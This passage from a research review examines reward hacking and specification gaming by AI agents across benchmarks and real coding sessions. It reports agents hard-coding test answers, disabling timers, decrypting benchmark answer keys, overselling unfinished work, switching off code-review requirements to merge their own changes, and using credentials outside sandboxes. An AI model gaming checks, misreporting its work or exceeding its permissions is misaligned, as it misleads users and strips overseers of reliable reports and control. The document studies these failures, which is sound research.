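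Zhao and colleagues call this a "reward hacking gap", but it is also unclear whether the gap measures gaming. In some cases it does. In one run, an agent that had to write a C compiler instead submitted a program that stored the expected outputs of the visible tests. It passed 97% of those tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure around the agent kept whichever version scored higher on the visible tests, so it discarded the real compiler.

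But when Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs, they found that deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, the agent had written features that worked separately but not together. Weaker models had larger gaps than stronger ones, which is what we would expect if the gaps came from inability. Thaman found the opposite pattern among OpenAI's models: o3 solved more tasks than GPT-4o and also exploited far more often.

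A large gap can arise without any gaming. Suppose every feature works alone, but each pair of features has a 5% chance of failing together. A test that combines five features involves ten pairs, so it passes with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The visible tests would all pass, and the gap would be about 40 points. Larger programs have more connections between their parts, so the gap would grow with program size even when the work is honest but imperfect.

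Zhao and colleagues showed agents tests that combine features, which should have closed the gap if agents lacked only information about what the hidden tests demanded. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler and barely moved on several others. The database task has only 11 held-out tests, so its 26-point improvement amounts to about three tests.

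SpecBench also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human supervision and without reference to the benchmark. The compiler had a gap of 14.5 points, almost entirely because it accepted invalid programs, which the tests used during its development had never checked for. Claude could hardly have gamed SpecBench's visible tests without seeing them, so this gap reflects incomplete testing during development.

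SpecBench is therefore better evidence that visible tests become less reliable as programs grow than that agents become more inclined to cheat. Either problem misleads an overseer who relies on the visible tests, but the remedies differ. Removing an agent's permissions may prevent an exploit, but it won't help a model that can't make two features work together.

An earlier experiment, which Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, held the tasks fixed and varied only how long the agent searched. Three models tried to speed up 43 small programs for graphics processors over 100 rounds of editing. The agents saw how fast each program ran alone, but the real goal was to speed up the training of a whole AI model that used it. The share of tasks with a visible improvement exceeded the share with a real one by 26.4 percentage points after 10 rounds and by 57.8 points after 100.

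This resembles the curve that Gao and colleagues found for reward models, where the proxy score kept rising after real quality had stopped improving. It is fairly direct evidence that more optimization pressure widens the gap between score and quality on a fixed task. It doesn't measure intent, because an honest improvement to a part that wasn't slowing down the whole system would also raise only the visible score.

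### One model on two sets of tasks

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) reports a much larger contrast. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran an early version of o3 on two collections of tasks. It found gaming in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. Gaming was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of research problems in AI engineering, which implies a rate of about 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually gamed the task in every run.

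The RE-Bench tasks look more open-ended, since many ask the agent to make something as fast or as good as possible. But METR offers three other explanations. On RE-Bench, o3 could read the entire scoring function, which made it easier to bypass and may have prompted the model to think of doing so. The tasks may also have been harder, and METR used different scaffolding, the software that connects a model to its tools and feeds back the results.

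METR's first explanation seems to conflict with Thaman's, since o3 gamed more when it could see how METR would score it, while Thaman's agents gamed more when they couldn't see what the grader would check. The two are compatible if seeing the scoring code helps an agent find an exploit, while seeing the success criteria helps it confirm that honest work will pass. An agent would then be most likely to game the task when it can find a weakness in the grader but can't tell whether its honest solution is good enough.

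The experiments on puzzles and hard variants support difficulty as a factor in gaming. The evidence on scaffolding is mixed. When Prasad and colleagues moved two models from their usual scaffolding to a shared one, GPT-5.4's rate of gaming rose by about 5 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell by about 4, though neither change was statistically significant. But in SWE-Marathon, a later set of very long programming tasks, GPT-5.5 cheated in 57% of its failed runs under one scaffold and 24% under another. These figures cover only failed runs on half of the tasks, so they don't directly give the effect on all runs.

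METR also looked for gaming differently on RE-Bench and HCAST. On RE-Bench, staff inspected runs with suspiciously high scores, then read every run in the three groups of tasks where they had found gaming. HCAST scores can't exceed 1 and many of its tasks are pass or fail, so a high score there isn't evidence of gaming. METR instead had another model flag suspicious runs for staff to check. When METR tried both methods on one set of runs, both found the same two cases, the model alone found two more, and the search for high scores alone found one more. The closer reading of RE-Bench runs could explain some of the 43-fold difference, but probably not most of it.

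The capped scores may also matter because an agent that has honestly passed a pass-or-fail task gains nothing more by cheating, whereas a higher score is always possible on a task with no ceiling. METR doesn't separate this from its other explanations.

A one-week course project gives some independent support for the high rate on RE-Bench. *Reproducing METR's RE-bench reward hacking results*, the post describing the project, reports that o3 gamed all 10 runs of one RE-Bench task, according to a model acting as judge. This result confirms that o3 readily games the task but can't show why.

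### Tasks that take hours

The longest tasks are in *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents 20 projects that would take a human expert 40 to 400 hours, such as building a C compiler or a chat service like Slack. The agents had two to ten hours. Each of 13 combinations of model and scaffold attempted every project five times, for 1,300 runs in all. No combination succeeded in more than 30% of its runs.

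They then used a language model to help audit the full record of every run. In 13.8% of runs, the agent took at least one step toward an exploit, such as probing the grader. In 10.2%, or 132 runs, it submitted work that contained a deliberate bypass. GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22%, compared with 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7.

Desai and colleagues give three reasons to expect more gaming on very long tasks. First, an agent with several hours has time to examine the files, the visible tests and whatever it can find of the grading system, and some attempts at gaming took more than 30 or 40 steps. Second, large projects need several kinds of grading, and each may have its own weak point. Third, exploits take less work, with attempts using 5% to 45% as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) as honest runs on the same project.

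In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to rebuild Kubernetes, a large system for managing servers, in another programming language. After about 25 steps, it concluded that doing the task honestly was infeasible and began planning how to defeat the tests. This fits Thaman's account, in which the effort required to do a task honestly triggers gaming.

None of the 132 bypasses earned any reward. Before releasing the tasks, Desai and colleagues told agents to look for ways to cheat, and they patched 12 exploits that turned up. They also ran further checks during grading. The result shows that careful designers can keep cheating from earning reward even on tasks that last for hours, but it doesn't show that ordinary projects are equally safe. The audit could also have missed some cheating, because an exploit that got past both the grader and the audit would count as an honest success.

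SWE-Marathon has no short tasks for comparison, so it can't show that length raised the exploit rate. Comparisons with other studies don't suggest a simple relationship between length and gaming. Claude Opus 4.6 gamed 76% of its runs on the small tables that Prasad and colleagues built, while its successor, Opus 4.7, submitted a bypass in one of its 200 multi-hour runs. The models and definitions differ, but other features of a task can easily outweigh any effect of length.

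Gaming attempts were concentrated in projects that asked for a copy of an existing program, where success is exactly defined. This also counts against a simple link between openness and gaming. In an analysis of failed runs on ten of the projects, the judge found cheating in 25 of 61 failures on a Java programming tool that had to match an existing product's behaviour. It found none in 61 failures on a biology problem that asked for the best possible match between two protein networks and left the method to the agent. A comparison of two projects is only weak evidence that agents game less when they have more choice.

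### When exploits occur during a run

Longer tasks give agents more chances to cheat only if the chances keep coming. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni analyzed 160 gamed runs on command-line tasks. In half of them, the first exploit came in the first quarter of the run, and in most it came in the first half. If the risk were low and constant, only about a quarter of the first exploits would have come in the first quarter. An agent that hasn't cheated by the middle of a task may therefore be less likely to start. However, the solution was in a folder that an agent would probably notice when it first looked around. Exploits that take 30 or 40 steps to work out could follow a very different pattern.

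Discovery was slower in the Wordle experiments, where Roth, Samanta and colleagues had three models play ten games in a row with memory of the earlier ones. The models often needed several games to find the hidden solution, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. The researchers call hacking "addictive", but the models may have repeated it simply because an agent that remembers where the answers are has little reason to go back to guessing. A single discovery can affect all later work, so a long assignment with memory may be riskier than the same work split into separate sessions.

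### What each study varied

These studies mostly varied the length or difficulty of the task. None compared a vague goal with an exact one, or a narrow set of tools with a wide one, while holding the rest of the task fixed. Difficulty has the most consistent support here as a cause of gaming, but it isn't a form of openness, since a task with a fixed procedure can still be hard.

| Study | What varied | Dimension of open-endedness | What else changed or was missing |
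|---|---|---|---|
| Thaman, chains | One to seven steps | Horizon | Verifiability, from step five |
| Thaman, hard variants | Amount of honest work needed | None directly (difficulty) | Hidden checks, decoys, time and memory limits |
| Roth and colleagues, puzzles | Five levels of difficulty | None directly (difficulty) | Length of the game, which shrank in Wordle |
| Roth and colleagues, command-line tasks | Time the models needed | Horizon | Difficulty and type of task |
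| Prasad and colleagues | Rows of data | None directly (size of input) | Ease of the honest solution |
| Zhao and colleagues, program size | Lines of code | Horizon | Lines per visible test, programming language, difficulty |
| Zhao and colleagues, search length | Rounds of editing | None directly (optimization pressure) | Honest improvements with no wider benefit also count |
| METR | Two collections of tasks | Several at once | Visible scoring code, difficulty, scaffolding, capped scores, detection method |
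| Desai and colleagues | Model and scaffold, on long tasks only | None | No short tasks for comparison |

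## Gaming in short, closed tasks and explanations other than openness

Agents often game tasks that take a few minutes and have one right answer. This would be rare if a wide choice of strategies were the main cause of gaming.

The customer-service test described earlier is one of eight settings that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built. Average exploit rates across the models were highest in an easy programming puzzle, a multiple-choice question and a sales job.

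The puzzle comes from LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems, and the researchers made one of the puzzle's tests wrong. The model gets three attempts and sees the expected answer for each test, so it can pass them all by adding a special case that returns the wrong answer for the faulty test. The multiple-choice question is about general knowledge, and the researchers state in the prompt that the grader will give the most points for a particular wrong answer.

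In the sales job, the model plays an agent who is $45,000 short of quota on the last day of the quarter. It reads eight email threads and records the confirmed sales in a spreadsheet. Only one sale, worth $30,024, is valid. To reach the quota, the model has to record a sale that breaks the rules, such as one that belongs to a colleague or one that the customer's chief executive hasn't approved yet.

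All three tasks are narrow, with an exact score, few possible actions and only a few turns. They show that agents can game a task that isn't open. But they can't show that openness has no effect, because all eight settings are short and the researchers measured gaming differently in each. In the customer-service setting, for instance, a model that withheld the rating link from everyone would get an exploit rate of zero.

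Some of the gaming may also come from confusion about the instructions. In the sales prompt, the quota is the "top priority" and the model is only asked to "avoid" discounts over 10%. A model could also read the note about the grader as an instruction. But Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that at least one model had a low exploit rate in most settings, which suggests that the right behaviour was usually clear enough.

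### Tests that no honest program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) used wrong tests on a larger scale, with 103 hard LiveCodeBench problems and 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. A language model changed one expected answer in each task's tests or added a test that contradicted an existing one. The prompt told agents to follow the written specification and to stop and report any faulty test, so an agent that passed every test had cheated.

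GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed answer and on 54% of those with a contradiction. On the LiveCodeBench puzzles with one changed answer, it cheated on only three problems (2.9%). Some of its methods were inventive. For example, when a test required an error code to equal two different strings, GPT-5 created an object that counts as equal to any string.

The gap between the two collections may partly reflect openness. On a SWE-bench task, the agent has to find the relevant files and choose a repair, while on a puzzle it only has to write a single function. The agents also had more tools on SWE-bench, and Zhong and colleagues found that agents generally cheated more when they had more tools. But tools can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5's cheating rate on the puzzles stayed near zero even with them.

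The wording of the prompt made an even larger difference. Replacing a looser prompt with the strict one cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% on short puzzles with contradictory tests, but only from 66% to 54% on the larger SWE-bench tasks.

Agents cheated more on easier SWE-bench tasks than on harder ones, whereas some experiments found that gaming rose with difficulty. No honest solution can pass every test in these SWE-bench tasks, however easy they are, so difficulty mostly affects how hard it is to cheat. An agent's special case for the wrong test counts as cheating only if the agent also passes all the sound tests. An agent that is willing to cheat half the time, and can pass the sound tests on 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, will have measured cheating rates of 45% and 15%. The same effect could explain why Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues saw more gaming on easy puzzles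 than on hard ones.

### The same kind of puzzle with an honest solution

Most real tasks have an honest solution. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems, 145 of which had sound tests. Each agent could edit any file in its folder, which held the problem, most of the tests and the script that ran them. The researchers used hidden tests, checks for edited files and language-model judges to flag suspicious work, which they reviewed by hand.

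On the sound problems, OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5) gamed one, Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4) gamed three and Google's Gemini CLI gamed one, for a total of 5 in 435 runs, or 1.1%. The other nine problems had tests that rejected some correct answers or contradicted the problem statement, so an honest solution could easily fail. On those, the agents wrote test answers directly into their programs in 9 of 27 runs, or 33%.

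These figures leave out what Gabor and colleagues call heuristic solutions, which handle many of the test inputs but don't solve the general problem. Claude Code submitted one on about a fifth of the sound problems. Counting heuristic solutions as gaming would raise the overall rates to 8.3% and 44%, so the contrast would shrink but remain large.

Nine problems is a very small sample. Gabor and colleagues identified two of the nine only while reviewing runs, and they mainly reviewed runs that looked suspicious, which could have exaggerated the contrast. But even if the agents gamed all six runs on those two problems, they also gamed 3 of the 21 runs on the other seven.

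However, impossible tasks don't always lead to gaming. GPT-5 gamed four of the nine faulty problems here but almost none of the impossible puzzles in ImpossibleBench. Gabor and colleagues suggest that models are more willing to hard-code an answer that is correct but arbitrary than one that is wrong. The strict prompt in ImpossibleBench probably also contributed to the difference.

### Training as a rival cause

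Reinforcement learning is a form of training in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well, including any gaming.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models from before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the later model gamed more, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. A 170% increase would raise a rate of 10% to 27%. On average, the exploit rate rose by 301% in the coding settings and by 43% in the others. Much of this training used maths and coding problems, so gaming rose most on the tasks most like those used in training.

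Part of the increase in gaming may reflect greater ability, since one setting requires the model to work at a command line and the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough to game it. The pair from the OLMo family had the smallest increase, but its earlier model had already learned from the written reasoning of two models trained by reinforcement learning and may have picked up some of their behavior.

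Letting a model reason for longer during the task had a weaker effect. All six models gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them, and every model had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced gaming. The two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning as with any amount of it. This suggests that gaming does not come mainly from a longer search for strategies, but the evidence is limited because the exploits in these settings are easy to find without a long search.

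Gaming doesn't require reinforcement learning. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites models trained on labelled X-rays to detect pneumonia. The models picked up signs of which hospital had taken the scan, since some hospitals had more pneumonia cases, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans. The task was narrow and involved no choice of actions.

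### Models that side with their grader

Reinforcement learning might teach a model specific tricks or a general habit of working out what the grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for the general habit, which they call reward-seeking. It is hard to see from behaviour alone, because a model trying to do what its users want and a model trying to do what its grader rewards act alike whenever the grader rewards what users want.

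The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents saying that OpenAI's grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy writes in the style its documents say the grader prefers, the model is putting the grader's preference ahead of the users'.

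They applied this method to four snapshots of o3, taken during a single run of reinforcement learning without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later snapshots sided more with the grader. The snapshots differed much less on conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership.

A further test required the model to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, then gave it a task that it could finish only by breaking the promise. An early snapshot broke the promise 40% of the time after reading documents that said the grader rewards finished tasks, and 24% of the time after reading documents that said it rewards honesty. For a late snapshot, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

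The late snapshot might have absorbed the documents better. Højmark and colleagues examined this explanation and found it inadequate, and better absorption would probably also have widened the other conflicts. Still, the evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short, simple programming tasks, and the trend was mixed on two of the four main tests.

They also tested two models that Redwood Research, a nonprofit, had trained on coding tasks where editing the tests was rewarded. The average shift toward the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. Practice at gaming seems to make models attend more to graders in general, though how much varies a lot between models.

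### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

A formula in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how a behaviour spreads during reinforcement learning. With each batch of training, its log-odds (the logarithm of the odds that the model shows it) change as follows:

change in log-odds = κη × g

Here g is how far the behaviour's reward lies above that of the alternatives, in standard deviations, and κη is a constant that depends on the training method. Beam's developers estimated κη from one run and used the same approach to predict gains in reward across 318 runs. The predictions correlated with the actual gains at 0.79.

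A behaviour's final frequency therefore depends on both its initial frequency and how much reward it earns. Zhao and colleagues cite a consistent result from *Countdown-Code*, another 2026 study, in which a model learned from examples that included 1% cheating and then gamed heavily during reinforcement learning.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL*, a post about a mathematical toy model, proposes that greater training diversity is one such pressure, making reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

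Beam's formula shows why this could happen. Suppose a trick works in only one environment, while the habit of working out what the grader rewards is equally successful in every environment. The trick's odds start 100 times as high as the habit's, and each batch that rewards a behaviour adds 0.01 to its log-odds. If all 1,000 batches come from the trick's environment, both log-odds rise by 10 and the trick's odds stay 100 times as high. If the batches are spread evenly over ten environments, the trick's log-odds rise by only 1, while the habit's still rise by 10. The difference of 9 multiplies the habit's relative odds by e⁹, or about 8,100, so they end up about 81 times as high as the trick's.

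This example assumes the advantage stays constant, although it would normally shrink as a behaviour spreads. It also assumes that a habit learned in one environment carries over fully to the others. Enough variety in training can also make reward-seeking dominant in the toy model of *Physics of RL*, even if it starts out very rare.

If the hypothesis is right, training on varied tasks can teach an agent a habit of gaming that could appear in any task, including a closed one. Companies that train agents on a wide range of open-ended work might see more gaming on simple jobs too.

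### Which causes come with openness

The best-supported cause of gaming in these experiments is that an honest solution is impossible or very hard. Letting the agent stop and flag the task for a person can help a lot. When Zhong and colleagues added this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Long projects are often hard, but closed tasks can also be impossible to complete honestly. A refund agent that must close 50 cases an hour, when honest work allows 40, has very little freedom and a strong reason to cut corners. A more open task might let it find a better method or settle for partial success.

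A visible score also seems to contribute to gaming. Hiding the tests in ImpossibleBench reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, although the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Exact scores are more typical of closed tasks, since a goal such as "make customers happier" is hard to test. Jobs such as "reduce customer losses" are risky exceptions, because the agent is free to choose its method but has one number to improve.

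Low verifiability is the cause of gaming that most often comes with openness, but agents can game a task even when the results are easy to verify. In the puzzles with a wrong test, the agents could see exactly what the grader checked. Gaming may still be harder to detect in larger tasks. Zhong and colleagues had language models look for cheating in the agents' records, and the models caught 86–89% of it on the puzzles but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. Large tasks could therefore seem safer than they are because some gaming goes unnoticed.

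A model's training history is the same whatever task it is given. In the eight settings that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built, Grok 4 gamed the most and the Claude models the least, though all of them faced the same choices. General ability is not a reliable guide either, since Rogero finds mixed results on whether more capable models game more often. A shop that replaces the model behind its refund agent can therefore change the risk of gaming without changing the task.

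## Unexpected strategies in realistic evaluations and everyday use

Evidence from realistic evaluations and everyday use includes strategies that no experimenter thought of, but the rates are much harder to interpret than those from controlled experiments. In most controlled experiments, researchers plant a shortcut or know where one is, so they can count how many agents take it. Nobody plants shortcuts in ordinary work, and few companies check every run for them.

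### Cheating on METR's hardest tasks

The broadest investigation so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and to private information about how staff use and monitor them. METR investigated whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but couldn't make it very robust. Part of its evidence was how agents behave on hard tasks.

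METR found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks, often in elaborate ways that METR thinks humans wouldn't consider. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes several cases. One agent that had to speed up a program disabled the timer. Another had to recreate a program from scratch and tried to make its version secretly run the original. A third got hold of the answer key, then made its answer worse so that a perfect score wouldn't give it away.

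Agents also broke explicit limits on method. Claude Opus 4.6 had instructions to use GPT-3.5, an older model, through an account that turned out to have no credit. It noted that the scorer tested only the outputs, so it found someone online offering a free AI model and used that instead.

The highest rate comes from MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR in which an agent recreates a complex program without seeing its source code. METR found that Opus 4.6 tried to game the task in about 80% of its attempts on an early version, as Rogero notes. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports cheating in 16% of successful runs on METR's hardest tasks in general, a share that METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes as a minimum.

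The 80% counts every attempt to cheat, including those that failed, while the 16% counts only runs that seemed to succeed. Cheating can make up a larger share of successes on hard tasks without becoming more common. Suppose cheating works in 5% of runs regardless of difficulty, while honest work succeeds in 70% of easy runs and 25% of hard ones. Cheating then accounts for about 7% of the successes on easy tasks and 17% on hard ones. The 16% is useful to someone deciding whether to trust a finished result, but it can't show that difficulty makes agents more inclined to cheat.

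### Tasks with a score to climb

METR found that when progress is easy to verify, as in recreating a program or making it faster, agents can complete projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They are much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an adversary. METR's explanation is that agents do well when they can "hill-climb", which means making many small attempts, getting quick feedback on each and keeping whatever works.

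80,000 Hours gives an example of a task where hill-climbing is difficult. Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, four days of internet access and instructions to make as much money as possible, but it made nothing over four runs.

That task does have an exact score, measured in money, but it lacks quick feedback. An agent can run a set of tests hundreds of times in a day, while it may wait all four days to learn whether a business idea works. The refund agent told to "reduce customer losses" also gets slow feedback, because its actions take time to affect losses.

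Failure on such tasks often looks like poor judgment rather than gaming. In another of 80,000 Hours' examples, Andon Labs put an AI in charge of a shop in San Francisco. The AI ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them for sale, and its scheduling mistakes closed the shop for three days. A spending limit might have helped.

METR's comparison is about how well agents perform, so it doesn't show that they cheat less when there is no score to maximize. Cheating is also easiest to catch on tasks whose results take little effort to check. If an agent padded a strategy document with invented market research, the cheating might never be counted.

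### Agents that look for the answers

BrowseComp is a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Each question has one right answer, but the agent can search for it in any way. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*, in 2 of the 1,266 tasks Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking a test, identified which one, and found and decrypted the answers. It tried the same strategy in 16 more tasks but ran into technical obstacles. If all 18 cases came from a single pass through the benchmark, they make up 1.4% of the tasks.

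The model started with honest work and turned to the benchmark only after hundreds of failed searches, in one case after processing about 30 million tokens. This fits the experiments in which agents gamed more as honest work became harder. The new strategy didn't always help. In four cases, the model stopped looking for the answer to search for the benchmark and never gave a usable reply.

The Decoder also gives rates of 0.87% for several copies of the model working together and 0.24% for one working alone. These rates seem to include more than hunts for the benchmark. Anthropic's correction to its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 lists 11 unintended solutions for the group setup and 3 for the single agent, which match the two rates exactly. Anthropic says the problems it reran had "leaks", so some of the agents may simply have come across answers that other people had posted.

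A higher rate for the group would fit the theory that more search finds more exploits. With only 14 cases, though, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 6% of the time if the two setups had the same underlying rate. The leaks also had little effect on the group's score, which fell from 86.81% to 86.57% when Anthropic blocked them and reran the 11 problems. The agents still solved 8 of the 11.

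Anthropic doesn't consider the behaviour a security problem, because nobody had restricted how the model could search. That seems fair, but decrypting the answers still fits Krakovna and colleagues' definition of specification gaming. It is also a good example of what a model can do when its method is left open.

Looking up answers can be far more common on tasks that give an agent less freedom. Rogero cites an audit by the coding company Cursor of 731 Claude Opus 4.8 runs on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks with exactly defined success criteria. An auditing model classified 63% of the successful solutions as retrieved from a known fix. Retrieving a fix can be gaming in a test, even though it is often sensible in real work.

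In the most serious known case, in July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were supposed to be exploiting software flaws in a cybersecurity evaluation, and some had been given impossible tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation's scorer worked rather than stealing the answers.

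### Real coding sessions

Evaluations may exaggerate gaming because they use unusually hard tasks and automatic scores. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, published in August 2026 by the AI research organisation Transluce, looked at 8,600 sessions of real coding work. Some came from the public dataset SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce staff.

The researchers used a language model to look for two behaviours. "Overselling" means leading the user to think the work is more complete or better tested than the evidence in the session supports. "Monitor evasion" means weakening a review or a test without the user's permission, for instance by deleting a failing test. A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into a live product. The researchers then had a second model argue against every severe verdict.

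| Severe behaviour | SWE-chat sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

In one severe case, a project required a reviewer to approve any change before it was merged into the main code. The agent switched off the requirement, merged its own change and switched the requirement back on. In another, the agent was supposed to interview the user about a design, but the tool for asking questions was broken and returned 16 empty replies. The agent invented the user's decisions and saved them in a file that other agents would treat as final.

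These behaviours aren't quite the same as specification gaming, because an ordinary request has no score. But the user's approval can take the place of a score, and an agent that falsely reports that tests passed may win that approval without doing the work.

The rate of monitor evasion depends heavily on who is in the sample. The 1.9% amounts to about 95 sessions, and Transluce found that one user accounted for almost half of them. That user's projects had explicit code review rules, so the agents had more to violate. Many other sessions had no review at all, so evasion was impossible. For the same reason, an agent with no constraints would show no evasion. The near-zero rates in Transluce's own sessions could reflect fewer rules, easier work or closer supervision, as well as better behaviour.

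Some of the reasoning that Transluce quotes doesn't fit well with the idea that open-ended tasks are the main problem. In these cases, the agents broke rules because the task seemed too simple to need them. One agent was supposed to follow a workflow that the user had explicitly chosen. It considered doing so, then decided that the job was a "small, well-defined fix that doesn't need the full workflow machinery" and skipped the workflow. Transluce found that agents often bypassed checks because they considered a change minor.

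The true rates could be higher, because the judges had trouble spotting lies by omission, such as an agent calling its work ready without mentioning that it never ran the required review. They could also be lower, because some users seemed content for the agent to skip a check, even though they never said so.

### Lower rates in newer models

Gaming and rule-breaking can fall sharply from one model to the next. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a model Anthropic released in November 2026. Anthropic tested the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox and recorded how often it used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Claude Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, another recent model.

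However, Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was in a test, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. If the model behaved perfectly whenever it suspected a test and otherwise behaved just like Mythos 5, it would have to suspect a test in about 92% of scenarios to bring the rate down from 39% to 3.1%. That is possible, since the UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases in one of the Institute's tests.

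A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing its behaviour because of it, though. Opus 5.5 offers some reassurance, since it presumably voiced suspicion less often and still had almost the same low rate. Most of the improvement is probably real, but nobody knows how much of it carries over to ordinary work.

Other measures have moved the opposite way. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, the version in between, was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and an outside tester saw it exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files beyond its environment. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, up from 7% for the previous model. A company can't assume that an upgrade will make its agent safer on every kind of task.

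### Incidents without a count of tasks

None of this evidence establishes whether gaming is more common in open-ended tasks. That would require knowing how many tasks of each kind the agents attempted, which companies rarely publish.

Incident counts alone don't show which kind of task is riskier. Suppose a company finds 60 incidents in closed tasks and 40 in open-ended ones. If its agents carried out 900,000 closed tasks and 100,000 open-ended ones, the open-ended tasks were six times as risky. If the task totals were reversed, the closed tasks were more than 13 times as risky.

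METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue that accompanies the Frontier Risk Report, contains 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded the task's limits and used deception. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own evaluations but included only the 18 incidents that seemed most interesting in a quick review. Another 24 came from public documents, including 21 from Anthropic's reports on its own models. Anthropic's large share probably reflects how much it publishes more than how its models behave.

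METR notes that no agent in the catalogue effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. This offers limited reassurance, because an agent that successfully hid its tracks would be unlikely to appear in the catalogue. METR also warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

Even when a company publishes a total, the incident rate depends on which transcripts it counts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems. The company's original search found three of them in about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations, or one in 47,000. A later search of about 481 million transcripts of many kinds found all four, or one in 120 million, and nothing else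 as severe. The second rate is so low mainly because the later search included a huge number of transcripts in which such an incident was very unlikely.

All four incidents also occurred in evaluations from the same outside partner. The partner told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake had left it connected. The faulty test environment explains the cluster better than how open-ended the tasks were.

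Rates of unwanted actions also depend on the unit being counted. In its monitoring of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single outputs from the model), compared with rates of nearly 2% in SWE-chat. But a long coding session can contain hundreds of completions. If each one had an independent risk of 0.01%, about 2% of sessions with 200 completions would include an unwanted action. The two figures could therefore describe similar behaviour, although Anthropic and Transluce didn't count the same things.

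Better investigations of individual incidents won't fill this gap on their own. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR wants investigators to answer, such as which safeguards were active and whether a particular training run had reinforced the behaviour. The answers could explain why one group of agents misbehaved. To compare open-ended tasks with closed ones, a company would also have to record the uneventful runs, sort them by how much freedom the agent had, and check a random sample of each kind equally closely. The last step matters because Zhong and colleagues found that gaming is harder to spot in larger tasks.

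## Limiting how hard an agent optimizes

A shop worried about its refund agent could leave it all its tools and choices but have it search less hard for the best score. This approach, called mild optimization, is attractive for open-ended tasks because nobody has to list the possible exploits beforehand. However, most of the proposals are older than today's agents and have been analyzed mathematically more than tested.

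### Why "good enough" can still be extreme

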